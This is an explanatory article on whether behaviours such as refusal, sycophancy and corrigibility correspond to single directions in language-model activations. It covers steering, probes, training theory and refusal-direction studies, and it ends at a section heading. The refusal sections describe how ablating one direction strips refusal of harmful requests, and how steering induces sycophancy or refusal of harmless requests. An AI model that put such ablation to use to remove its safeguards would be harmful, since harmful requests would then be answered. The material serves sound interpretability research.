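# When a behavior can be captured by a single direction in activation space

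## What does it mean for a behavior to be a single direction?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists step by step, and turns the result back into text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers encode, and they often report that a behavior, such as refusing a request or flattering the user, "is a direction". They mean that if each list is treated as a point in a high-dimensional space, the behavior corresponds to one line through that space. Points far along the line go with the behavior, and pushing a point along the line while the model runs can cause it. If such a claim is true, researchers can use the direction to monitor the behavior with little computation, and to change it without retraining the model.

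The idea comes from word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for single words. In 2013 researchers noticed that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman". The modern version is called the linear representation hypothesis, a family of claims that networks encode concepts as directions or low-dimensional linear subspaces of activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that its meaning was not the same in all of them.

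### Activations, directions and a worked example

A language model maps each token, which is a word or piece of a word, to a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer and token is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the list it receives and adds the result to that list. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

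Real activations often have more than a thousand numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose researchers record four activations. The two with the behavior are (3,1) and (3,−1), and the two without it are (1,1) and (1,−1). The averages are (3,0) and (1,0). Subtracting the second from the first gives the difference-in-means vector, (2,0), and dividing that by its length gives the direction as a unit vector, (1,0). To project an activation onto this direction, we multiply its coordinates by the matching coordinates of the unit vector and add the products. For (3,1), this gives 3×1 + 1×0 = 3.

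| Activation | Behavior | Projection on (1,0) | After adding (2,0) | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | present | 3 | (5,1) | (0,1) |
| (3,−1) | present | 3 | (5,−1) | (0,−1) |
| (1,1) | absent | 1 | (3,1) | (0,1) |
| (1,−1) | absent | 1 | (3,−1) | (0,−1) |

Any threshold between 1 and 3 on the projection separates the two groups. A linear probe is a classifier trained to make this separation. It takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, adds a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. Weights (1,0) and constant −2 would work here.

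Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to activations while the model runs. Adding (2,0) to (1,1) gives (3,1), which is one of the activations with the behavior.

Any activation is the sum of a multiple of the direction's unit vector and a remainder at right angles to it. Ablation removes the first part and keeps the remainder. Both (3,1) and (1,1) become (0,1), so the direction no longer carries any information about the behavior. But even the activations without the behavior had a projection of 1, not 0, so ablation moves all four points to a place where the researchers recorded no activations. Only experiments can show how the rest of the network responds to such points.

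### Where researchers get their vectors

The usual raw material is the contrastive pair, two inputs or completions that differ in whether they show the target behavior. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set out a recipe that later studies often reuse. They took two-option questions such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They appended the answer letter that matched the behavior to one copy, here corrigibility (acceptance of correction), and the other letter to a second copy. They recorded the activation at the answer letter in both copies, subtracted, and averaged over the whole dataset:

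v = average over pairs of [activation with matching answer − activation with opposite answer]

During generation, they added a multiple of v to the activations at one layer, at every token position after the user's prompt. When they tried different layers, the effects were largest around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

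The smaller model generated a response calling eating only dessert "a great idea" when the sycophancy vector was added at twice its length, and a refusal to recommend the diet when the same amount was subtracted. In the larger model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the corrigibility vector added, and 0.45 with it subtracted. Larger multipliers made the generated text worse.

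These pairs have a flaw because the two copies differ in the letter, A or B, as well as in behavior, and Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter. In the toy example, let the second coordinate represent the letter, with 1 for A and −1 for B. If the matching answer is A, the pair is (3,1) and (1,−1), with difference (2,2). If the matching answer is B, the pair is (3,−1) and (1,1), with difference (2,−2). The average of these differences is again (2,0), so the effect of the letter cancels as long as A and B are the matching answer about equally often.

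However, the individual differences do not agree with each other at all. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction. To calculate it, multiply their matching components, add the products, and divide the sum by both lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For (2,2) and (2,−2) it is 0. Researchers use the term directional consistency for how closely the differences from single pairs line up, which can be low even when the average looks clean.

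Unlike difference vectors and probes, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to name the behavior beforehand. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how an encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of coefficients, most of them zero, and a decoder multiplies each coefficient by its own dictionary direction and adds the results. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the use of many coefficients. Researchers then label each coefficient according to the texts that make it large. Several groups have steered models with these directions, and *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) summarizes their results as showing that the directions "can sometimes" serve as control handles.

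### Four claims in one sentence

"Refusal is one direction" can mean that an observer can detect refusal by measuring a model's activations along that direction. It can mean that adding the direction produces refusal, or that removing it suppresses refusal. It can also mean that the same direction does these things across all topics, languages, and phrasings of the prompt.

The four recorded points in the toy example settle only the claim about reading, and only for those points. The claims about addition and removal concern what later layers do with a changed activation, which unchanged activations can't show. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between the formation of a representation (the information is there, in linear form) and its use (the model's output depends on it). A successful probe is evidence only of formation.

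Adding a direction can produce a behavior even when ablating it doesn't remove the behavior, and the reverse can also happen. If a model has two separate routes to refusal, pushing along one may be enough to make it refuse, but ablating that one leaves the other intact, so the model still refuses. If refusal instead requires two components at once, ablating either one stops it, but adding either one alone does nothing. The effect of addition also depends on the vector's length, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) observe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, while ablation depends only on the line the vector spans.

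The claim about contexts is the most demanding. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) orders the possible meanings of "linear direction" from weakest to strongest. In the weakest sense, the feature correlates with the projection onto the direction in some contexts. A stronger sense requires the direction to be the same across contexts and languages, so that "actor" minus "actress" points the same way as "husband" minus "wife" and the German "Mann" minus "Frau", though the differences may vary in length. Still stronger senses require that moving along the direction changes the strength of the feature smoothly, and that different features lie at right angles, so that changing one leaves the others alone. Braun regards these as idealized criteria and thinks that partly meeting them is often enough for steering. That seems right, but it also means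 that a successful steering experiment provides little evidence of which criteria the direction meets.

### Three formal versions

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) is the most cited attempt at exact definitions. It defines a concept as anything that can vary on its own, such as whether a text concerns a man or a woman. Each concept is specified by counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". The paper distinguishes three versions of the hypothesis.

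- Subspace: the differences between the members of all such pairs lie along one common line.
- Measurement: a linear probe gives the probability that the concept takes a particular value.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the value of the concept without changing other concepts.

The measurement version is the same as the claim about reading. The intervention version is stricter than the claim that adding the direction produces the behavior, because a vector that turned "king" into "queen" and also switched the text into French would fail. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) restates the intervention version as two conditions. Adding any positive multiple of the direction must raise the probability of the attribute, and it must not change the probability of any attribute that can vary independently. The subspace version is closest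 to the claim about contexts, although it applies to word pairs rather than prompts. None of the three versions covers ablation.

At the last layer the versions connect, and the argument is short. The model turns a context x into a vector λ(x) and has a fixed vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where the dot stands for the same multiply-and-add operation as in a projection. Take the ratio of the probabilities of "queen" and "king". The normalizing constant cancels, and

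log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x) · [γ(queen) − γ(king)].

If the subspace version holds for the output words, the bracket on the right is a positive multiple of the same vector g for every male–female pair. The log-odds are therefore a linear probe, a weighted sum of the coordinates of λ(x) with weights proportional to g. For intervention, Park and colleagues need a vector l with l·g > 0 and with l·g′ = 0 for the vector g′ of every independently variable concept. Adding l to λ(x) then shifts the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of French over English. The probe's vector g and the steering vector l belong to different spaces and need not coincide.

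The same paper points out that multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix, and the context vectors by a compensating matrix, can change the cosines between concept directions without changing any output probability. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine whether two concepts are "nearly orthogonal" in the ordinary sense. Park and colleagues therefore use a different inner product, under which independently variable concepts are orthogonal. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors, and under it g and l become the same vector.

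Not all of this carries over to behaviors. The derivation needs the final conversion to probabilities, so the guarantees apply only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, whereas experimenters mostly steer in the middle of the network. The evidence for orthogonality has also weakened, since random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. Counterfactual pairs suit concepts with a natural opposite, though a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the definitions to concepts without one, such as whether the output is about an animal.

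### All features or some

The hypothesis is also ambiguous in scope. *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a strong form, in which networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some features that way. Smith judged that considerable evidence supports the weak form but that the strong form is much more speculative, because confirming any number of directions doesn't show how the network handles everything else. Smith mainly criticized the strong form combined with the further assumption that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand, and later wrote that, for this combination, "wrong" would have been a better word for the title than "could be wrong".

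The weak form has the opposite problem, since it is hard to see what could refute it. Lee and colleagues point out that its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature was not one of the "some". Someone interested in a particular behavior also can't use the weak form to tell whether that behavior is included.

### Linear does not mean one-dimensional

Many papers use "direction" and "one-dimensional subspace" interchangeably. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025), for instance, explains "directions" as one-dimensional subspaces when it states the hypothesis. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) more carefully describes features as lying in linear subspaces, which are usually lines but can be more complex.

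In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah corrects an influential definition that he and colleagues published two years earlier. He writes that the definition mixed up being one-dimensional with behaving linearly in the mathematical sense. Features behave linearly if they combine by addition and grow more intense by scaling. A feature can have both properties and still occupy a plane or a larger subspace. Olah considers linearity much the deeper idea. He thinks most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but would have to go "back to the drawing board" if linearity failed.

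A second toy example shows that a single direction can detect a behavior without being enough to remove it. Suppose activations without the behavior sit at (0,0), and activations with it sit at (2,0) for half of the requests and at (0,2) for the other half, with stronger cases further out along the same two lines. The representation is linear, because everything in it adds and scales. The difference-in-means vector is (1,1), and projection on it detects the behavior perfectly, since cases with the behavior score about 1.4 or more and all others score 0. But adding (1,1) to (0,0) gives (1,1), which matches neither kind of case, and ablating the direction from (2,0) leaves (1,−1). Returning both kinds of case to (0,0) requires removing the whole plane, whether we call the behavior one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional ones.

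Researchers have found larger subspaces in real models. *Talking Heads* describes layers that write features into low-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream for later layers to read, including a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2. Days of the week, which form a circle, are another example.

### Model, layer, feature and dataset

Lee and colleagues argue persuasively that the question of whether the linear representation hypothesis is true has no answer as it stands, because results depend on too many choices. For example, the same GloVe word embeddings scored 75% on one test of analogies of the king–queen type and below 30% on a larger one.

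Their remedy is to make the claim falsifiable by first fixing four things: the model, the location of the activation in the network, the definition of the feature, and the distribution of inputs. The claim also needs an error measure and a tolerance. The feature is then linearly represented in that setting if some linear function of the activation predicts its value with an average error within the tolerance. Claiming that the model also uses the representation requires specifying an intervention and checking that it changes the output as expected.

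The standard example is a small transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that a non-linear probe could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, but that linear probes did poorly. This looked like evidence that the model encoded the board non-linearly.

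Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained a linear probe to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move, instead of "black", "white" or "empty" as the earlier probe had. The black-or-white probe scored between 62% and 75%, depending on the layer, while the mine-or-yours probe passed 99% in the second half of the network. Always guessing the likeliest state of each square already gives about 62%, and the scores include empty squares, which both labelings treat alike, so 75% overstates how well the older probe identified color. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) obtained almost the same figures, from 90.8% up to 99.5%, and explains that the new labels are natural because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are one's own.

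An idealized example shows why relabeling matters. Suppose a disc's first coordinate is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and its second is 1 on odd-numbered moves and −1 on even-numbered ones. On odd moves "mine" means black, and on even moves it means white, so black discs sit at (1,1) and (−1,−1), and white discs at (1,−1) and (−1,1). Both averages are (0,0), so the difference-in-means vector is zero, and no straight line separates the colors. Within the odd moves alone, "black" does have a direction, and within the even moves it has the same direction reversed. So whether "black" is a direction in this model depends on the dataset, and whether disc ownership is linearly represented depends on whether the labels are "mine" and "yours" or "black" and "white".

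Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They added the probe's vectors to the residual stream to flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.7 without the intervention to 0.10, about as good as the 0.12 achieved by the earlier, more elaborate non-linear method. This worked only when they intervened at enough layers. The experiment supports the claim that adding these directions changes the model's moves as predicted, but it does not show that the directions are necessary. Late in the game, the model often settles on legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, which hints that it has another way to find them.

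The Othello result supports the hypothesis for this model. But if researchers can redefine a feature after a probe fails, they can keep redefining it until some version succeeds, so they have to define the feature before testing it. A claim that a behavior like corrigibility "is a direction" therefore has to specify how the behavior is measured, on what data, and in which model. For example, Panickssery and colleagues added a vector at layer 13 of the larger Llama 2 chat model and measured the probability of one answer letter over another on 50 held-out questions. Extending their result to free conversation or a newer model would be a separate claim. According to Lee and colleagues, why a feature takes linear form in some of these settings and not in others is still an open problem.

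## Why would training turn concepts into directions?

Training adjusts a language model's weights to raise the probability of the next token in a large body of text. That objective doesn't involve directions, so any linear structure is a by-product. The architecture is part of the reason it arises. A typical layer first takes weighted sums of its inputs, then applies a non-linear function. If a feature lies along a direction, a single neuron in the next layer can pick it out with one weighted sum, whereas a feature stored non-linearly would take more than one step. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) attributes this argument to Elhage and colleagues (2022). The argument explains why linear features would be easy for later layers to use, but not why training produces them or for which concepts it does so.

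### Word vectors and the statistics of text

The first attempts at an answer tried to explain the king–queen pattern in word embeddings. Methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe compute their vectors from counts of which words appear near each other, and one explanation of the pattern is based on ratios of these co-occurrence frequencies. For example, "beard" appears more often near "king" than near "queen", perhaps by about the same factor as it appears more often near "man" than near "woman". If the two factors match for every word in the vocabulary, the logarithms of the frequencies satisfy king − queen = man − woman exactly, and word vectors that reproduce those logarithms satisfy it too.

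Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, give a reason why the factors would match. In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute multiplies the word's probability of co-occurring with another word by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute. Switching one attribute changes the sum by the same amount whatever the other attributes are, so the analogies hold exactly. The model also explains an earlier finding that an analogy survives even when researchers delete from the corpus all the word pairs that exemplify it. The direction comes from how each word co-occurs with the rest of the vocabulary, so "king" need never appear next to "queen".

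On this account, a concept gets a consistent direction to the extent that it affects the surrounding text independently of other attributes. Many relations between words don't seem to meet that condition, which would fit GloVe's much lower accuracy on the larger of the two analogy tests.

### From log-odds to displacements

A language model computes a new vector for every context, so we need a different argument for these vectors. It comes from the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. At the last layer, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are λ(x)·g, where λ(x) is the context's vector and g = γ(queen) − γ(king) is the difference between the two word vectors. Adding a fixed vector l to λ(x) changes the log-odds by l·g, which is the same in every context because it doesn't depend on x. If l·g = 2, the odds of "queen" over "king" rise by a factor of about 7.4. Considering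 only these two words, the probability of "queen" would rise from 9% to 42% in one context and from 50% to 88% in another.

We can also derive the geometry from the probabilities. Suppose that in every context that leaves a person's sex open, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal those of "woman" over "man". Let e be the difference between the two difference vectors, [γ(queen) − γ(king)] − [γ(woman) − γ(man)]. Then λ(x)·e = 0 for all these contexts. If the context vectors λ(x) span the whole space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so e is zero and the two difference vectors are identical. If they span only a subspace, the difference vectors have the same projection onto it but can differ outside it.

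Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this. Their theorem requires the log-odds to be the same in every context that leaves the concept open, which is true if concepts occur independently in the training text. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. For example, gender is not independent of occupation, because text about medieval rulers mentions men more often than text about midwives does.

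### What gradient descent adds

Their second argument drops that condition. It relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to lower the training loss. Jiang and colleagues model language as a set of binary concepts. A context fixes some of them and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not sex, and the next word, "king" or "queen", determines the sex. Every combination of concept values has its own token, and the model stores a freely adjustable vector for each context and each token.

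In a context that fixes the sex as female, "king" has probability zero, which a softmax can approach but never reach. Training therefore keeps increasing the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by making the dot product of g, the difference between their vectors, with the vector for "female" contexts ever larger. For the same reason, it makes the product of g with the vector for "male" contexts ever more negative. This amounts to training a linear classifier on two points. Earlier work on optimization proved that gradient descent on such a problem converges in direction to the separator with the widest margin. That direction is unique and depends only on the two context vectors. The difference between "woman" and "man" has to separate the same two vectors, so it converges to the same direction, although the loss doesn't require the two differences to agree.

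That proof keeps the context vectors fixed. If training also updates them, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other with equal lengths, the difference between the context vectors also aligns with g. The same direction can then be used to read the concept and to change it, without the special inner product of Park and colleagues.

The theorems cover one binary concept at a time. They keep only the zero-probability part of the loss and assume a model with no layers, whose context vectors are entries in a lookup table. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the token differences for a single concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or higher. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with the matching word-pair directions than with most others, but the cosines were much lower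 than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues take this as strong support, but it is a weak test because any model that predicts French words after French text and Spanish words after Spanish text must have some alignment of this kind, however it was trained.

The LLaMA-2 result is therefore weak evidence about gradient descent in particular. But the theory does predict that missing data can make one concept's direction depend on another concept. In an illustration with three concepts, training on too few kinds of context gave the second concept one direction when the first was present and another when it was absent. Training on more varied contexts separated the two concepts. A trait that the training text nearly always ties to something else could have the same problem, although Jiang and colleagues found that linearity in their simulations mostly held with incomplete data.

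### How closely the directions align

Real networks seldom reach the perfect alignment that this limit implies. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) solves a small case exactly to find out why. The data has two binary concepts, shape and color. The paper measures the cosine similarity between "red square minus red circle" and "blue square minus blue circle", a form of directional consistency calculated from group averages.

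Each group's average activation is a sum of a part that depends on shape, a part that depends on color, and an interaction that depends on the combination. Let S be the shape part and I the interaction. The shape difference is 2(S + I) among red objects and 2(S − I) among blue ones. If S and I are at right angles, the cosine between these is

(1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |I|² / |S|².

So the directions agree perfectly only if there is no interaction. Both the inputs and the targets that the network learns to output have a ratio of this kind. For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that the cosine after training follows the same formula, with ν replaced by √(ν_inputs × ν_targets). For example, if the raw inputs have ν = 1, their shape directions are unrelated, with a cosine of 0. If the targets have ν = 0.25, theirs have a cosine of 0.6. The trained network's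 shape directions then have a cosine of 1/3. If either ratio is zero, the cosine after training is 1, so the earlier results about perfect alignment are a special case.

Alignment can rise above its final value before that endpoint, and with very small initial weights it stays near 1 for a long time, so an early checkpoint might have a cleaner direction than the finished model. Extra layers bring the final cosine closer to that of the targets, so depth helps when the targets are cleaner than the inputs. Yang and colleagues also prove that, for two common kinds of non-linear function, applying the function never improves the alignment of activations.

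They tested this last result on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, with 18 translation concepts such as English to Spanish. Replacing the non-linear function in one late block with one that returns its input unchanged improved alignment for all 18. Probes transferred to new cases at least as well as before for 17 of them, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. The exact solutions require symmetric data and an output layer that is always at its optimum, so for language models they are more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting exact values.

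### Frequency in the training data

How often a concept occurs should matter too. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, training picks up the strongest statistical patterns first. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for an effect of frequency in real models, using factual relations such as country and capital. For each relation, they fitted one linear map, a matrix plus a constant vector, from the subject's activation in a middle layer to the last-layer activation that yields the object. They then used the map to edit the subject's activation, for example so that the model would say Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. Their main score was the share of edits that succeeded.

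Merullo and colleagues also counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text. In the OLMo models, this count correlated with the score at r = 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the object's. Average scores passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. They could also examine earlier checkpoints of the OLMo models, where it made little difference when in training a relation reached the threshold.

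Frequent relations are also the ones that models recall most accurately, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In one exception, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given a few examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. These pairs had co-occurred about 21 times on average. The model evidently recalls these facts in some way that a single linear map doesn't capture. The study is correlational, however, because nobody varied the counts to see whether the maps appeared or vanished. A linear map is also a weaker finding than a direction, because it sends each country to its own capital, which adding a single vector to every country would not do.

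### More features than dimensions

A model that gave each concept a direction at right angles to all the others would run out of room, since a space has only as many such directions as dimensions. Superposition is the storage of more features than that, in directions that overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, projecting the activation onto the first direction gives

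f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃.

The last two terms are interference. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the reading is 1. If the second is also active at strength 1, the reading falls to 0.5. If all three are equally active, the activation is zero, the same as if none were. Steering also causes interference, because adding the first direction lowers the readings of the other two.

In a space with many dimensions, the overlap between any two directions can be tiny, but many small overlaps add up. Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions are needed to keep the total small. Suppose there are n features, at most k of which are active on any input, and linear probes must recover each one to within an error ε. If every pair of feature directions overlaps by less than ε/k, the active features contribute less than ε of interference in total. Random directions achieve this in about k² log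 n dimensions, for a fixed ε. Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement can do much better, even with separate directions for storing and reading features.

Since n appears only inside the logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Doubling k, the number of simultaneously active features, roughly quadruples the width that linear probes need but only about doubles the width that the best non-linear methods need. So a feature can be stored as a direction even when no linear probe reads it accurately. The quadratic growth applies when a probe must be guaranteed to work on every possible input. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that about k log n dimensions are enough for any given input with high probability. A probe in a narrower layer could therefore do well on typical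 prompts and still fail on unusual combinations of features.

When feature directions overlap, the vector that reads a feature also differs from the one that writes it. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1,0) and "happy" along (1,1). The probe (1,−1) reads "cat" without picking up "happy", because its dot product with (1,0) is 1 and with (1,1) is 0. The probe for "happy" is (0,1). If we steer with the "cat" probe by adding (1,−1), the "cat" reading rises by 2, but the "happy" reading falls by 1. Adding (1,0) instead raises the "cat" reading by 1 and leaves the "happy" reading unchanged.

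### From the next word to a behavior

The softmax argument applies only to the last layer, but experimenters get their best results in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six traits, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, in which probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. They list this mismatch as an open problem. A displacement δ in a middle layer passes through all the later layers before it reaches the softmax. For small δ, the log-odds change by about g·J(x)δ, where the matrix J(x) describes how the later layers respond near context x. Because J(x) depends on x, the same δ can have different effects in different contexts. The fitted maps of Merullo and colleagues are averages of such matrices, so their success suggests that for frequent facts the later layers respond in much the same way across subjects. There is no comparable evidence here for behaviors.

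Traits also lack the word pairs that the proofs need, since no two tokens differ only in honesty. Panickssery and colleagues use two-option questions that reduce a trait to a choice between "A" and "B", but this doesn't solve the problem at the last layer, where adding a fixed vector multiplies the odds of A over B by the same factor on every question. If the corrigible answer is A on half the questions and B on the other half, the vector helps on one half and hurts on the other. A vector that makes the corrigible answer more likely on both halves has to act earlier, before the model has converted its choice into a letter. This may be part of why middle layers work better, and it means that the last-layer theorems can't explain their success.

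The closest thing to a theory of why a trait becomes a direction concerns truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, start from the idea that false statements cluster. In a corpus of news articles, two events described in the same article were both labeled certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the following text better. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences with two subjects and two attributes, such as a country and a capital followed by a person and a nationality. In each sequence, either both attributes were correct or both were random.

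Ravfogel and colleagues traced the mechanism in a one-layer version of their model. The layer combines the attribute it has memorized for the subject with the attribute in the text, with opposite signs. When the two match, they cancel, which leaves a shorter vector. A normalization step then rescales all vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into one a linear probe can detect. They prove that without normalization, no linear probe could separate true from false at that point in their model. During training, the network memorized the facts first, and the truth direction appeared later.

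This shows how text statistics can produce a direction for something more abstract than a word pair. However, "true" in this model means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject, and the direction tracks whether the preceding text is true, which is different from whether the model's own answer is honest. A similar account of refusal would have to start from other data, because chat models learn much of their refusal behavior in a later stage of training, from examples and feedback that developers choose. None of these analyses includes that stage.

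## Is refusal a single direction?

Researchers have tested the single-direction claim on refusal more than on any other behavior. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known result in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors from harmless to harmful instructions at many layers and token positions, and kept one.

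Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Ablating its direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and barely changed their scores on most tests of general ability. So in these models, one direction was enough to produce refusal, and refusal of harmful requests depended on it.

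Arditi and colleagues called this an "existence proof" and left open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger". Their models normally refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the difference between the average activations reflects both whether the request is harmful and whether the model is about to refuse.

### Harmfulness and refusal

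In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds formatting tokens. At the end of the request, activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer lay near other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused, so the same request lay near harmless ones that the model answered.

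The difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests at the earlier token gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering experiments can't distinguish them.

Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness vector changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal vector left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal vector doesn't change the model's judgment of harm. This doesn't quite follow, because a vector that simply promotes negative words would also leave the answer at "No". In their bomb-making example, the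 refusal vector changed "Certainly" to "No", which points to that explanation. When a reader raised a similar objection under their post on the forum LessWrong, they replied that the direction may work in a "more shallow" way, by eliciting refusal words. The evidence about the harmfulness vector is stronger, because that vector made the model answer "Certainly", which a general push toward refusing would not do.

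*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a related separation in OLMo-3, a newer model with public checkpoints from throughout training. Ablating the refusal direction reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero but hardly changed the model's moral judgments. The moral features formed during pretraining, when the model learns to predict general text. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its counterpart in the pretrained model, so later training must have built most of it.

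Harmfulness still influences refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found that swapping the harm component of the activations between matched requests changed refusal about as much as swapping a broader set of moral features. In a Llama model, however, refusal depended on the broader set, so the inputs to refusal seem to differ between model families.

### Cones of refusal directions

Averaging produces one direction but can't show whether other directions would also work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for others. They counted a direction as a refusal direction if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely and ablating it suppressed refusal of harmful requests without changing responses to harmless ones.

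They then looked for whole cones of such directions. A cone here is the set of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the b's are unit vectors at right angles and the λ's are zero or positive, but not all zero. With b₁ = (1,0) and b₂ = (0,1), the cone is a quarter of the plane. It includes (1,1) but not (1,−1), because subtracting a vector that promotes refusal would work against the other one. Every direction in the cone has to qualify, including the mixtures. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models.

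A cone alone does not prove that refusal has several mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two coordinates exceeds 3, and that harmful requests are at (2,2) and harmless ones at (1,1). Adding any vector of length 2 with no negative coordinates to a harmless request raises the sum to at least 4, so the model refuses. Ablating (1,0) from a harmful request leaves (0,2), whose sum is 2, so the model no longer refuses, and ablating any other direction in the same quarter-plane leaves a sum no larger than 2. Every direction in this two-dimensional cone therefore passes both tests, even though refusal depends on a single number, the projection on (1,1).

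Two directions can be orthogonal and still affect each other. Ablating one leaves the projection on the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer examined.

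The researchers trained directions to meet this condition as closely as possible and found several that still controlled refusal, although each additional one was weaker. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one, which the researchers take as evidence of distinct mechanisms. But in the toy example, ablating both coordinates also lowers the sum more than ablating one, even though there is only one decision. The experiments show that refusal depends on several separable parts of the activation, but those parts may all feed into the same decision.

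### Eleven kinds of refusal

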